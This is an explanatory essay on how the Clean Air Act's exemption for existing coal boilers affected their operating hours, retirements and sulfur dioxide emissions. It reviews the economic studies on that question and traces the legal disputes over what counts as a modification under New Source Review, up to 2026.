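The exemption raised a boiler's chance of survival, operating hours and emissions less when the boiler faced a stricter state limit or 1971 standard. A rough calculation from the figures in the table gives about 1,900 extra hours a year for an exempt boiler of average size with the average chance of being in a nonattainment area. The actual average was 787, and most of the difference presumably comes from the state limits and the 1971 standard.

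The same limits had almost no effect on boilers that already needed a scrubber. This is consistent with compliance costs being behind the results, because a boiler with a scrubber usually meets a looser state limit at no extra cost. It is also some of the better evidence that the regression reflects the effect of regulation and not just age. If age alone explained the difference between old and new boilers, it would be something of a coincidence for that difference to shrink where old boilers faced costly rules of their own.

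The nonattainment result is shakier. Taken literally, the exemption helped a small boiler survive in an area with clean air but made one in a nonattainment area less likely to survive, since 3.2 minus 4.9 is negative. Bialek and colleagues suggest that the advantage may have been smaller in nonattainment areas because states took further action against their dirtiest plants, or because owners cut emissions voluntarily while the press and local politicians were watching. But the theory also gives a reason to expect a larger advantage there, since anyone replacing a boiler in such an area has to buy offsets, which should make an existing boiler more valuable.

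The data are too limited to settle this. Only about 1 percent of the 192 boilers that needed scrubbers, or roughly two, were in nonattainment areas. The estimate depends on comparing exempt boilers in those areas with this tiny group, so it deserves much less weight than the result for state limits.

### When the extra hours occurred

The exemption added about 1,000 operating hours a year until around 2010. After that, Bialek and colleagues could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. By then, natural gas had become cheap and EPA had announced new rules for coal plants. The effect on survival remained positive but varied much more from year to year. The difference in emission rates narrowed throughout the period, as some owners added scrubbers and others lost the exemption by modifying their boilers.

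When the researchers repeated the analysis for each hour of the day, they found that the exemption added about 16 minutes of running time to every hour, again for the smallest boilers. The effect was no larger at night, even though demand is low then and a utility can choose which boilers to keep going. However, the data record only whether a boiler was running, not how hard, so the study may miss part of the shift in output. For example, the figures would not show a utility turning a boiler with a scrubber down to half power at night while keeping an exempt one at full power.

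Part of the cost advantage comes from the electricity that a scrubber uses. From 2008 to 2017, non-exempt boilers delivered about 92 percent of the electricity they generated to the grid and used the rest on site. After adjustment for age and size, exempt boilers delivered a larger share, by well under one percentage point. Bialek and colleagues concluded that this difference was too small to be the main reason exempt boilers ran more.

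### From boilers to tons and dollars

To estimate the pollution that the exemption caused, Bialek and colleagues assumed that coal plants would have generated the same amount of electricity without it. Let *H* be the total number of hours that all coal boilers run in a year, and *H*ₒ the hours that exempt boilers run. If *e*ₒ and *e*ₙ are the hourly emissions of exempt boilers and boilers with scrubbers, total emissions are

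*E* = *H*ₒ*e*ₒ + (*H* − *H*ₒ)*e*ₙ = *H*ₒ(*e*ₒ − *e*ₙ) + *He*ₙ.

The last term is the same with or without the exemption. *H*ₒ is the number of exempt boilers, *N*, times the average hours each one runs, *h*. The exemption changes *h*, *N* and *e*ₒ, which gives

Δ*E* = (Δ*h* × *N* + Δ*N* × *h*)(*e*ₒ − *e*ₙ) + Δ*e*ₒ × *H*ₒ.

Exempt boilers added to pollution by running more hours, retiring later and emitting at a higher rate. The first two matter only because they shift generation from boilers with scrubbers to dirtier ones.

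The working paper's averages show roughly how large each channel is. Assume that a megawatt-hour takes 10 million Btu of coal, so that exempt boilers emitted 6.8 pounds per MWh more than the others. For one megawatt of exempt capacity:

| Channel | Calculation | Extra sulfur dioxide per year (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 787 × 6.8 | 5,400 |
| Higher emission rate | 2.05 × 6,072 | 12,400 |
| Later retirement, first year | 1.5% × 6,072 × 6.8 | 600 |

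Of the three channels, only later retirement has an effect that builds up over time. Each year the exemption keeps a few more boilers open, and most of those it kept open in earlier years are still running. At the working paper's retirement rates, about a quarter of the exempt boilers still running after 20 years would have closed without the exemption. By then, later retirement adds about 11,000 pounds a year, nearly as much as the higher emission rate does.

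Bialek and colleagues did the calculation county by county for about 500 exempt boilers. In 1998, the first year with adequate data, those boilers emitted 5.2 million tons of sulfur dioxide. Without the exemption, emissions would have been about 1.5 million tons, or nearly a third, lower. By 2017 the difference had fallen to about 0.5 million tons. The researchers then multiplied the tons in each county by an existing estimate of the harm from one more ton emitted there. This gave damages of $65 billion in 1998 and a little over $10 billion in 2017, in year-2000 dollars.

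The published article estimates damage of $2.5 billion, 26 times smaller than the working paper's estimate for 1998. The working paper's figures imply damage of about $43,000 per ton. At the same tonnage, $2.5 billion would imply less than $1,700 per ton, so the revision must reflect far fewer tons, far less harm per ton, or both. A change this large makes the dollar figure the least settled part of the study. The published figure, which Bialek and colleagues call conservative, is the better one to cite.

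In a 2023 talk, Bialek and colleagues called their estimate of the extra emissions a lower bound, because it assumes that coal plants would have lost no business to other fuels. The estimate also leaves out the carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and directly emitted particles that old boilers release.

Other assumptions work in the opposite direction. The working paper valued every ton at the harm done by one additional ton, which, according to the paper, tends to overstate the total. It also left out the effect of the national cap on sulfur dioxide, under which an owner who emitted less could sell the spare allowances to another plant or save them for later years. Other plants might therefore have emitted some of the 1.5 million tons, and the net benefit would have depended on where those plants were.

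### Whether the exemption caused the difference

Two possible objections are minor. The first is that owners rushed to start construction before the cutoff, leaving an unusual set of boilers in the exempt group. They had little time to do so, because the cutoff came only 13 months after the law passed in August 1977 and these projects need years of planning and approvals. The second is that owners chose whether to make the kind of upgrade that ended an exemption, and were more likely to upgrade a boiler worth keeping. Bialek and colleagues therefore classed each boiler by its original status, even if it later lost the exemption. This means they measured the effect of starting out exempt, which is probably smaller than the effect of remaining exempt.

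Age is the serious problem, because it largely determines whether a boiler is exempt. By 2017 almost no boiler that had needed a scrubber from the start was much over 35 years old, so exempt boilers aged 45 or 50 could not be compared with non-exempt boilers of the same age. The regression therefore relies on the assumption that each additional year of age has the same effect.

Bialek and colleagues argue that any resulting error makes their estimates too low. Newer boilers are more efficient and should run more and last longer, so if exempt boilers still run more and last longer after adjusting for age, the exemption's true effect must be larger than estimated. This is reasonable for efficiency, but the assumption about age could also make the estimates too high. Suppose the exemption has no effect, and every boiler has a 0.5 percent chance of retiring at age 10, 1 percent at age 30 and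 3 percent at age 50. The data contain exempt boilers aged 30 and 50 and boilers with scrubbers aged 10. A straight line through the two exempt ages rises by 0.1 points a year and predicts a rate of minus 1 percent at age 10. The actual rate is 0.5 percent, which is 1.5 points higher, so the regression would show the exemption lowering the retirement rate by 1.5 points even though it has no effect.

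These numbers are invented, and the real data have much more overlap in age. Still, they show that a straight-line adjustment can produce an effect as large as the working paper's when there is no real effect, if retirement speeds up in old age, as it very likely does.

To compare boilers of similar age, Bialek and colleagues looked only at those that started up between 1972 and 1994, and the effects were much weaker. For the smallest boilers, the effect on hours fell from 2,531 to 1,118 a year, and the effect on emissions fell from 3.9 pounds to a statistically insignificant 0.2. A simpler model, which estimates one average effect for boilers of all sizes and locations, showed 833 extra hours and 0.55 extra pounds in the full sample, but no significant difference in either among the boilers from 1972 to 1994.

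Part of this has an innocent explanation. Most exempt boilers from the 1970s had to meet the 1971 standard, so exemption from the later one gave them less of an advantage than it gave boilers from the 1950s. Errors in classifying boilers also matter more in this sample, because it is centered on the years when exempt status was hardest to determine. Still, the effects on hours and emissions come mostly from comparing boilers built decades apart.

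The researchers could not run this test for survival because too few boilers from those years had retired. Even the full sample has few retirements among boilers with scrubbers. If 14 percent of those 192 boilers retired, that is only about 27, compared with more than 500 in the exempt group. The estimate of how long boilers would have lasted without the exemption depends heavily on those 27.

Some exempt boilers entered service at the same time as boilers that needed scrubbers. This happened because the rules reached commercial and industrial boilers later than utility boilers, and because some utility boilers begun before the 1978 cutoff didn't start up until well into the 1980s. But commercial and industrial boilers made up only 2 or 3 percent of the exempt group and about 5 percent of the group that needed scrubbers, or roughly 30 boilers in all.

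The working paper probably also overstates its precision. It calculates standard errors as if each year of a boiler's operation were separate evidence, so the analysis of hours appears to have more than 10,000 observations. But a boiler that ran a lot one year will usually run a lot the next, and its original status never changes, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of boilers than to the number of boiler-years.

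Comparing exempt boilers with the others is also misleading when the exempt ones take business from them. If an exempt boiler runs 100 hours more and a boiler with a scrubber therefore runs 100 hours less, the gap between them grows by 200 hours, which overstates the exempt boiler's gain. The damage calculation assumes this kind of displacement. Bialek and colleagues added tests to the published article for spillovers between boilers, owners anticipating the rule, and nonlinear effects of age. The article still reports strong effects on retirement and hours, both larger than in the working paper.

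The estimates cover the NSR permit and the 1979 scrubber standard together, so they cannot show how much would have changed if Congress had ended the exemption from only one of them.

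## Earlier studies and other reasons old coal plants stayed open

The estimates by Bialek and colleagues depend heavily on comparing boilers built decades apart, so it matters whether economists using other data and methods reached the same conclusion. Most found that strict rules for new plants were associated with older equipment, but they agree much less on whether pollution rose as a result.

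### Utilities in the 1970s and 1980s

Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady published an early test of the theory on power plants in 1988. According to Stavins, they found less investment in new plants where air quality regulation was stricter, both in an analysis of changes over time and in one of differences at a given time. They then compared regulation with sulfur dioxide emissions and concluded that owners had put off retiring old plants and that the delay had held back improvements in air quality.

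Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue (1993) confirmed only half of this. They studied 44 privately owned utilities from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that regulation made the utilities' equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of about a quarter. But they found no statistically significant effect of older equipment on emissions. They also estimated that without regulation the utilities would have emitted 34.6 percent more sulfur dioxide per MWh, an increase of about 7.6 pounds.

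That last figure compares the rules with no rules. It includes any effect of the state limits on old plants, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the federal standards had covered old plants too.

The average age of a utility's equipment rises when the utility closes fewer old plants, but also when it builds fewer new ones. The scrubber standard covered plants begun after September 1978, and few of those were running by 1983. Much of the 3.29 years may therefore come from new plants that utilities cancelled or postponed, rather than from old plants that they kept open longer.

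The dates may also explain why age made so little difference to emissions. Keeping an old plant adds to pollution only if its replacement would have been cleaner. Stavins cites Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee's earlier finding that the fuel efficiency of new coal plants improved through the 1960s but levelled off in the 1970s. Heutel later estimated that, among coal boilers with the same type of coal and the same equipment, doubling a boiler's age raises its sulfur dioxide per unit of heat by only about 10 percent. In his estimates, a scrubber makes far more difference, cutting the emissions of a 20-year-old boiler on high-sulfur coal from 3.2 pounds per million Btu to 0.9. Even in 1985, only 15 percent of coal boilers had one.

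Both studies measured regulation by how much each state's air quality agency spent, which is a poor stand-in for the exemption. A state with a well-funded agency may be strict with old plants as well as new ones, which would weaken the incentive to keep old plants open. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a state with many old, dirty plants has more reason to spend on air quality. Neither study measured the exemption itself, though later writers often cite both as proof that it delayed retirements.

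*Capacity utilization and new source bias* (Stanton, 1993) examined how much utilities used their plants. Stavins reports that the results matched the prediction about operating hours, with utilities cutting output from new plants with scrubbers when demand was low and keeping older plants running at full capacity. Bialek and colleagues found no night-time pattern in their data, but the findings are compatible because those data don't show how hard a boiler was running.

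### Printing, paint and chemicals

In 1999, Arik Levinson published a more direct comparison. Some state rules on toxic air pollutants exempted existing factories and others did not, so Levinson compared the age of equipment in the two groups of states. He found no significant difference in commercial printing or paint manufacturing.

This is a fair test of the exemption, and the theory failed it, at least in these two industries. But the theory predicts a long delay only where compliance is expensive and equipment ages slowly, as with a coal plant that needs a scrubber. Bialek and colleagues cite EPA estimates that pollution controls make up 20 to 27 percent of the capital cost of such a plant and 23 to 31 percent of its annual generating cost. Compliance is very unlikely to make up nearly as large a share of a print shop's costs, and printing equipment probably goes out of date faster than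 a boiler does.

The effect also appears in other industries. Stavins describes a 2000 study by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson that covered several industries from 1963 to 1992. They found that New Source Review significantly reduced the number of new plants. Among makers of organic industrial chemicals, exempt plants survived longer, and the exemption kept some otherwise unprofitable ones in business. Becker and Henderson thought that a rule less dependent on age would have led existing plants to install controls much earlier.

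Byron Swift's work on combined heat and power, also summarised by Stavins, describes an extreme case of a costly rule that achieves little. A factory can burn gas in a turbine to make electricity and use the waste heat in its own processes. This replaces an old boiler and some electricity from a distant power plant, and it cuts nitrogen oxide emissions substantially even if the turbine has no additional controls. New Source Review required the controls anyway. Swift put their cost at more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, 25 to 75 times the cost of the same reduction from existing sources. At that cost, a factory owner may well keep the old boiler. Stavins adds that it is hard to say how much of the problem comes from treating new sources differently from old ones and how much from requiring a particular technology.

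### Boilers of the same age

Heutel's study is the most useful check on the results for coal boilers, partly because its data allow a comparison of exempt and non-exempt boilers of similar age. From 1985 to 1995, the federal survey covered about 1,800 boilers a year, including ones that burned oil or gas. In 1985, 87 percent of them were exempt from the New Source Performance Standards. Nearly all boilers from before 1970 were exempt and none from after 1978 were, but those that started up in between were a mix. Among boilers 16 to 25 years old, the exempt ones were less likely to retire than the non-exempt ones.

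This comparison avoids the worst problem with the later study, in which exempt boilers were on average 25 years older than the others. But fewer than 3 percent of boilers in either group retired in a given year, so the difference is based on a small number of retirements. Heutel also couldn't find out why some boilers of the same age were exempt and others weren't. It may have depended on when construction began, but some utilities may have bargained with regulators over a boiler's official starting date. If the utilities that bargained hardest had the most to lose, the two groups already differed in ways other than the exemption.

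In the same data, about 0.5 percent of boilers no more than 15 years old retired in a given year, compared with 7 percent of those over 35. This rise is steep enough to raise the concern that retirement speeds up in old age, which the straight-line adjustment for age in the working paper by Bialek and colleagues would miss.

### Simulating the end of the exemption

Heutel used these data to estimate a model of how owners make decisions, then changed the law in the model. The model treats the federal standard as a tax on sulfur dioxide per unit of fuel, which only owners of non-exempt boilers pay. Heutel chose the size of the tax and the costs of new boilers and scrubbers so that the simulated boilers behaved as much like the real ones as possible.

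In Heutel's simulation of ending the exemption in 1985, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year than they otherwise would have, and emissions were about 60 percent lower by 1995. Most of the additional replacements burned oil or gas. In a version of the model where owners had to replace coal with coal, emissions still fell by about 55 percent, because four times as many boilers had scrubbers by the tenth year.

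In a third version, Heutel made the tax depend on a boiler's total emissions instead of its emissions per unit of fuel, and ending the exemption then reduced pollution by only about 5 percent. Owners could lower their tax by running a boiler less, so they had less reason to replace it. Heutel prefers the original version because the federal standards have always limited emissions per unit of heat, and an owner can't comply with them by running fewer hours. That is a good reason to prefer the original estimate of 60 percent, but the estimate is imprecise because it changes so much with the form of the tax.

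The 60 percent looks too high for two other reasons. The model lets owners replace almost a fifth of the country's boilers in a single year, which nobody could have done in practice. It also puts the cost of a scrubber at about one-thirtieth that of a new coal boiler, far below the EPA estimates for pollution controls.

Bialek and colleagues estimated a smaller reduction than Heutel did, nearly a third for 1998, partly because they held the output of coal plants constant, whereas Heutel let owners switch to cleaner fuels. Many exempt plants had also cut their emissions under the national cap by 1998, which left less to remove. In a 1998 report that Heutel cites, Bruce Biewald and colleagues estimated that applying New Source Review standards to every plant would cut sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by 75 percent.

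Heutel also examined a stricter standard with the exemption left in place. When the tax rose by 10 percent, owners of exempt boilers replaced fewer of them, while owners of other boilers replaced more. Total replacements fell because there were so many exempt boilers. Emissions were still 10 percent lower after ten years, because most of the new boilers that were never installed would have burned coal.

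### Evidence from other countries

US federal law applies the same exemption nationwide, so a study of US plants has few places without it to use for comparison. Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues (2019), in *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, avoided this problem by studying coal-fired generating units in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012. They recorded each country's legal limits on nitrogen and sulfur oxides for new and existing plants, and analysed how long the units survived. The main result, as Bialek and colleagues report it from the version published in 2020, is that units retired at a significantly greater age where the rules differed more between new and old plants.

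The gap between the two limits fits the theory much more closely than an agency's budget does. The remaining problem is that governments don't set these limits at random. A country that depends on its old coal plants may spare them for that reason, and would probably have kept them open anyway.

### What the exemption cannot explain

Old coal plants were exempt in both the 1990s and the 2010s, but owners closed them much faster in the later period. They retired about 200 megawatts a year between 1989 and 1998. *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?* (Davis and Weber, 2025) gives a total of more than 130 gigawatts retired from 2011 to 2023, or roughly 10,000 megawatts a year. Something other than the exemption must account for most of that change.

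Part of the explanation for the slow years is that any new plant costs a lot to build, whether or not it needs a scrubber. When coal is cheap compared with gas, even an inefficient coal plant can make money, and when demand grows slowly, few owners need a new plant. Under those conditions, one would expect an expensive, durable plant to stay in use for a long time.

### How utilities earn money from old plants

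Davis and Weber studied another cause, the way many US utilities get paid. In most states, a utility has a monopoly in its area and a regulator sets its prices. The prices cover its running costs and a return on its rate base, which is the money it has invested minus depreciation. If a utility builds a plant for $1 billion and the regulator allows a 10 percent return, customers pay a return of $100 million in the first year. With depreciation over 20 years, the plant's value in the rate base falls by $50 million a year, so the return falls to $95 million in the second year.

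A utility that closes the plant after ten years takes the remaining $500 million out of the rate base and stops earning a return on it. If it keeps the plant and replaces worn-out parts, the new parts go into the rate base too. Higher fuel costs don't reduce its profit, because customers pay them.

In theory, a utility should be happy to close a plant once it has fully depreciated, because it can then build a new one and earn a return on it. Davis and Weber think this happens less often than one might expect. The regulator may decide that nobody needs a replacement, or that another company should build it. If the utility keeps replacing parts, the plant may never fully depreciate.

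Beginning in the late 1990s, utilities in about a dozen states sold hundreds of plants to companies that had to cover their costs by selling power at market prices. This allowed Davis and Weber to compare those companies with regulated owners. They followed every US coal and gas unit that was operating in 2010 and supplied power for sale. Their regulated group also includes units owned by cities, states, the federal government and cooperatives, which, like regulated utilities, can generally pass their costs on to customers.

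| | Regulated | Unregulated |
|---|---|---|
| Coal units operating in 2010 | 964 | 225 |
| Share retired by 2023 | 52.5% | 64.9% |
| Average age at retirement | 55 years | 49 years |
| Gas units operating in 2010 | 3,303 | 1,657 |
| Share retired by 2023 | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| Average age at retirement | 47 years | 39 years |

The unregulated gas units were newer, which is why the two groups could close the same share of units at such different ages. Davis and Weber adjusted for this with a statistical hazard model, which estimates the chance that a unit of a given age will close. They let this chance vary with the unit's technology and the decade it opened, and controlled for its size and regional conditions. Regulated units were 45 percent less likely to close than unregulated ones, or 41 percent for coal alone. A simpler version of the model implied that regulated units run 8.4 years longer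 on average.

Regulated owners also kept gas plants open longer, even though gas plants don't need scrubbers. Rate regulation therefore seems to lengthen a power plant's life even without the exemption. The estimate could be wrong, because the states that deregulated tended to have high electricity prices and may have differed in other ways.

Nearly all US plants had regulated owners until the late 1990s, so this is a good explanation for why plants of every kind lasted so long in that period. It doesn't explain well why exempt boilers outlasted others, because utilities owned both, and Bialek and colleagues also adjusted for the type of owner. If anything, rate regulation should have weakened the old-plant effect, because a utility that can charge its customers for a scrubber has less to gain from avoiding one. Stavins expected the exemption to matter more once owners had to compete.

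Some states have also intervened to keep coal plants open. American Action Forum's *Examining Policies That Preserve Coal in the Generation Mix* describes a 2021 law in West Virginia that encourages utilities to run their coal plants "at maximum reasonable output" for as long as the plants last. Since 2023, the state has also required owners to get approval from its Public Energy Authority before they start to decommission a plant. Davis and Weber found no sign that regulated units were less likely to close in major coal and gas states, so West Virginia may be unusual.

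### Why so many plants closed after 2005

Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The Roles of Energy Markets and Environmental Regulation*, tried to separate the causes of the closures. They modeled how owners of 3,500 generating units on the eastern US grid run each unit hour by hour and when they build or retire one. They began with what forecasters in 2005 had expected for 2015, then replaced those forecasts with what actually happened. Gas prices were 30 percent lower than forecast, mainly because of shale gas. Electricity consumption was 20 percent lower, and there was ten times as much wind power.

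These three surprises reduced coal plants' profits by 89 percent and explain 80 percent of the coal retirements between 2005 and 2015. Weak consumption hurt coal plants about as much as cheap gas did, and wind power hurt them much less. Linn and McCormack found that, after accounting for the market, the caps on nitrogen oxides and the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards had little further effect. The standards set limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, which existing plants had to meet from 2015.

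Linn and McCormack tested rules that made old plants more expensive to run. They did not test the scrubber requirement for new plants or simulate a world in which old plants had needed scrubbers since the 1970s, so their finding doesn't show that environmental rules have no effect on when coal plants close, or that the exemption never mattered. They studied why plants closed after 2005, whereas the old-plant effect concerns why so many were still open by then. In their account of the history, they cite the view that strict rules for new plants had made older ones retire more slowly than expected.

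The two findings are consistent. A gas plant needs no scrubber, so once gas became cheap, the exemption gave old coal plants much less protection. That would explain why Bialek and colleagues detected no extra operating hours after about 2010.

Linn and McCormack's result limits how much the exemption can explain. If cheap gas and weak demand were enough to close so many exempt plants within ten years, their long survival must have depended on expensive gas and growing demand as well as on the law. A 1990s estimate of the old-plant effect therefore shouldn't be applied to a period with different fuel prices.

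Researchers disagree about whether market forces or regulation contributed more to coal's decline. Drake and York studied 348 coal units that closed or switched to gas between January 2008 and September 2016. They concluded that federal regulation and an activist campaign against coal, which began in 2011, had a much larger effect on early closures than gas prices did. By contrast, Davis and Weber cite a study by John Coglianese and colleagues that attributes 92 percent of the fall in US coal production from 2008 to 2016 to cheap gas and 6 percent to environmental rules.

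Some of this disagreement may be about timing. If cheap gas has already made a plant unprofitable, its owner may keep it open until a new rule requires an expensive upgrade, then close it. Gas prices would be the main reason for the closure, though the rule would determine the year. A stronger argument for the market explanation is that Linn and McCormack's model reproduces the actual retirements and lets them remove one cause at a time. But if Drake and York are right, their result lends some support to the old-plant effect, because if applying rules to old plants closes them, exempting those plants probably kept them open.

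### Closures up to 2023 and the emergency orders since

By the end of 2023, owners had retired 652 (55 percent) of the 1,189 coal units in Davis and Weber's data. The retired units had opened in 1962 on average, well before the first federal standard, and were much smaller than the rest of the fleet. Most of the plants that Congress had expected to close by the late 1990s have therefore closed, about a generation later than expected.

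The market conditions behind these closures have started to reverse. Electricity demand is growing again, partly because of data centers, which makes old plants more valuable to their owners. The federal government has also begun ordering some plants to stay open. In May 2025, the Department of Energy used an emergency power in the Federal Power Act to stop the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing at the end of the month as planned. Such orders last up to 90 days, and the department renewed this one in August and November. In December 2025, it issued similar orders for coal units in Washington, Indiana and Colorado. The closing dates of these plants no longer reflect their owners' costs, so economists can't use those dates to measure what the exemption is worth.

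## How a plant could lose its exemption by being modified

Congress meant the exemption to be temporary. An owner who modifies an old plant has to meet the requirements for a new one, so in theory every exempt plant would either close or get modern controls when its owner rebuilt it. In practice, owners, regulators and courts have disagreed since the 1970s about what counts as a modification, and EPA has often changed its definition when a new president took office.

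### Changes that count

Under the Clean Air Act, an owner modifies a plant by making "any physical change" to it, or by changing how it operates, if the plant then emits more of any air pollutant. Under EPA's regulations, running an unaltered plant for more hours doesn't count as a modification.

A literal reading of the definition could cover a new valve, so EPA excluded "routine maintenance, repair and replacement". The D.C. Circuit narrowed the definition further in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979). It held that only a net increase in emissions across the whole plant counts and that EPA may disregard trivial increases. For sulfur dioxide, EPA set the threshold at 40 tons a year.

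The 40-ton threshold is very low for a coal plant. The old plant in the earlier example emits 20 pounds of sulfur dioxide per MWh. If its capacity is 500 megawatts, it emits 5 tons an hour at full power and reaches 40 tons in eight hours. A repair that prevents one day of breakdowns a year could push it over the threshold. Since most worthwhile repairs make a plant more reliable, owners depended heavily on the exclusion for routine maintenance, but EPA's regulations did not define "routine".

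### Wisconsin Electric's steam drums

The first big test involved Port Washington, a Wisconsin plant with five coal-fired units that had started up between 1935 and 1950. By the 1980s the units had deteriorated badly. Some had cracks in their steam drums, the large steel vessels in which steam separates from boiling water, and the owner, Wisconsin Electric, had shut one unit down for safety. The company planned to replace drums and other major parts so the plant could run until 2010, well past its scheduled retirement.

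Wisconsin Electric argued that this was routine replacement because it was installing equivalent parts and not enlarging the plant. EPA disagreed in 1988, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, largely upheld the agency in January 1990. The court considered the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. Utilities rarely replaced steam drums, and the company had itself described the work as a way to extend the plant's life.

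The company won on one point. EPA had calculated the increase in emissions for New Source Review as if the rebuilt units would run at full power all year, which they had never done. The court told EPA to reconsider. In 1992 the agency adopted what became known as the WEPCO rule, which let a utility compare its past emissions with a realistic projection of its future ones and leave out any increase caused by growth in electricity demand. According to Bushnell and Wolfram, the rule also implied that owners could make efficiency improvements that led a plant to run more.

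The case gave owners a reason to be careful about how they described work on old plants. The Congressional Research Service quotes an observer who noticed that many utilities were avoiding the term "life extension" for their spending on these plants, although extending the plants' lives was one of the main goals.

### The 1999 lawsuits

Coal plants normally run less as they age, because they break down more and burn more fuel for the same output, but in the 1990s the US coal fleet ran more. It produced 59.8 percent of its maximum possible output in 1989 and 68.7 percent in 1998, while its fuel efficiency barely changed. On a fleet of 300,000 megawatts, that increase equals the output of about 39,000 megawatts of additional plants, and owners had built fewer than 10,000 megawatts. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had become worthwhile to spend more than before on maintaining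 old plants. Yet few coal plants had ever applied for a New Source Review permit.

EPA suspected that owners had been rebuilding their plants without permits. In 1998 it asked several utilities for records of past work. On November 3, 1999, the Justice Department sued seven companies on EPA's behalf: American Electric Power, Cinergy, FirstEnergy, Illinois Power, Southern Indiana Gas & Electric, Southern Company and Tampa Electric. EPA also issued an order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. Several states and a coalition of environmental groups also sued American Electric Power.

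Some of the alleged violations dated back 15 to 20 years. EPA wanted the owners to install modern controls or close the plants, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, a five-year violation could cost about $50 million. EPA estimated that the controls could cut sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides at the plants by 85 to 95 percent. Because emission allowances were tradable, the national reduction in sulfur dioxide would probably have been smaller.

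Much of the disputed work was smaller in scale than the work at Port Washington. Owners had replaced worn boiler tubes and turbine blades, often with more reliable versions. The companies said EPA was reinterpreting the law to cover ordinary upkeep, and EPA answered that the projects had increased capacity and extended the plants' lives.

The dispute was largely about whether "routine" meant routine for the industry, as utilities argued, or for the individual boiler, as EPA argued. Every year, some utility in the country replaces a large set of boiler tubes, but a given boiler may need this only once or twice in its life. In August 2003, a federal court in Ohio adopted EPA's reading in a case against a FirstEnergy subsidiary. Later that month, a federal court in North Carolina adopted the industry's reading in a similar case against Duke Energy.

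Most of the companies settled. In 2007 American Electric Power agreed to pollution controls that the government expected to cost $4.6 billion. The campaign brought controls to many exempt plants, but only after years of litigation and about three decades after Congress passed the modification rule.

### The 20 percent rule

While the lawsuits continued, the Bush administration tried to define "routine" with a cost limit. Under the Equipment Replacement Provision, which EPA issued in August 2003, replacing parts with equivalent ones would count as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the price of replacing the whole generating unit. For a unit that would cost $500 million to replace, the limit was $100 million. An owner could have renewed most of a plant in stages without losing the exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram judged the threshold high enough to remove practically all risk that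 an existing plant would have to add controls.

The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule in December 2003, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2006 in *New York v. EPA*. The judges held that because Congress had written "any physical change", EPA could not exempt expensive projects that raised emissions. The decision left the older exclusion for routine maintenance in place, so owners and EPA went back to arguing over individual projects.

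### Duke Energy and the choice between hours and years

The Duke case reached the Supreme Court over how to measure emissions. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes at its coal plants in North and South Carolina. The work extended the life of the boilers and let them run longer each day, but it did not increase their hourly emissions.

The figures below show why this mattered. They are for the 500-megawatt plant described above, assuming new tubes let it run 1,000 more hours a year.

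| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide per hour | 5 tons | 5 tons |
| Hours run per year | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Sulfur dioxide per year | 25,000 tons | 30,000 tons |

The plant stays exempt under the hourly measure because its hourly emissions have not increased, but under the annual measure its emissions have risen by 5,000 tons, which is 125 times the threshold.

EPA uses hourly emissions for the New Source Performance Standards and annual emissions for New Source Review. Duke argued that this was unlawful because Congress had used the same definition of modification for both programs, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 2005. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in April 2007 in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*, holding that EPA could interpret the same word differently in two programs with different purposes. The case then went back to the lower courts,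 and Duke settled in 2015.

The choice of measure matters for old plants because a life-extension project usually keeps a worn-out boiler running more often, and an hourly test would miss nearly all of the resulting pollution. EPA proposed adding an hourly test for power plants in August 2018 and acknowledged that it would be more lenient, according to *New Source Review*, a timeline by Harvard's environmental and energy law program. The agency left the test out of its final rule the following year. The *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, a bill that has been on the House calendar since April 2026, would add a test based on the maximum hourly emission rate to the Clean Air Act.

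### EPA's changes in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has loosened the modification rule mainly by changing how EPA applies it. On September 15, 2025, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin reinstated a 2017 policy on the emissions forecasts that owners make before starting work (*EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, 2025). An owner who predicts no significant increase in emissions can generally go ahead without a permit. Under the policy, EPA won't "second-guess" such a forecast unless it contains a clear error or the owner has broken the record-keeping rules. Harvard EELP explain that the agency waits for five or ten years of actual emissions data before deciding whether to enforce. A plant whose forecast proves wrong may therefore run without new controls for those years.

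Three days later, *New Source Review Program "Reactivation Policy"* (Zeldin, 2025) ended a policy from the late 1970s on idle plants. EPA had presumed that a plant idle for two years or more had closed for good, so its owner needed a permit for a new plant before restarting it. The owner could rebut this by showing, for example, that it had maintained the plant and always meant to reopen it. In 2023 the Third Circuit rejected EPA's use of the policy against an oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands, because the Act requires a permit to build or modify a plant, not to operate one. Zeldin adopted that reasoning nationwide.

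An owner can now close an exempt plant for years and reopen it without a New Source Review permit, unless the restart requires changes that qualify as a major modification. This makes it cheaper to mothball an old coal plant in case electricity prices rise. National Law Review's *Permitting Reform Ahead* (2025) connects the change to demand from data centers, and projects that those in the US will need over 80 gigawatts by 2030, up from 25 in 2024. Restarting a long-idle plant often requires work beyond turning it on, so many restarts could still raise the question of what counts as a modification.

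The D.C. Circuit upheld another relaxation on July 28, 2026, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). EPA has long tested for a modification in two steps. It first asks whether a project would itself raise emissions significantly. If so, it asks whether reductions elsewhere at the plant would cancel the increase. A reduction counts in the second step only if it is enforceable and occurs between five years before construction and the time of the increase. Until 2018, EPA counted only increases in the first step. It then began to let owners subtract reductions in that step too, without the same conditions, and made this a formal rule in 2020.

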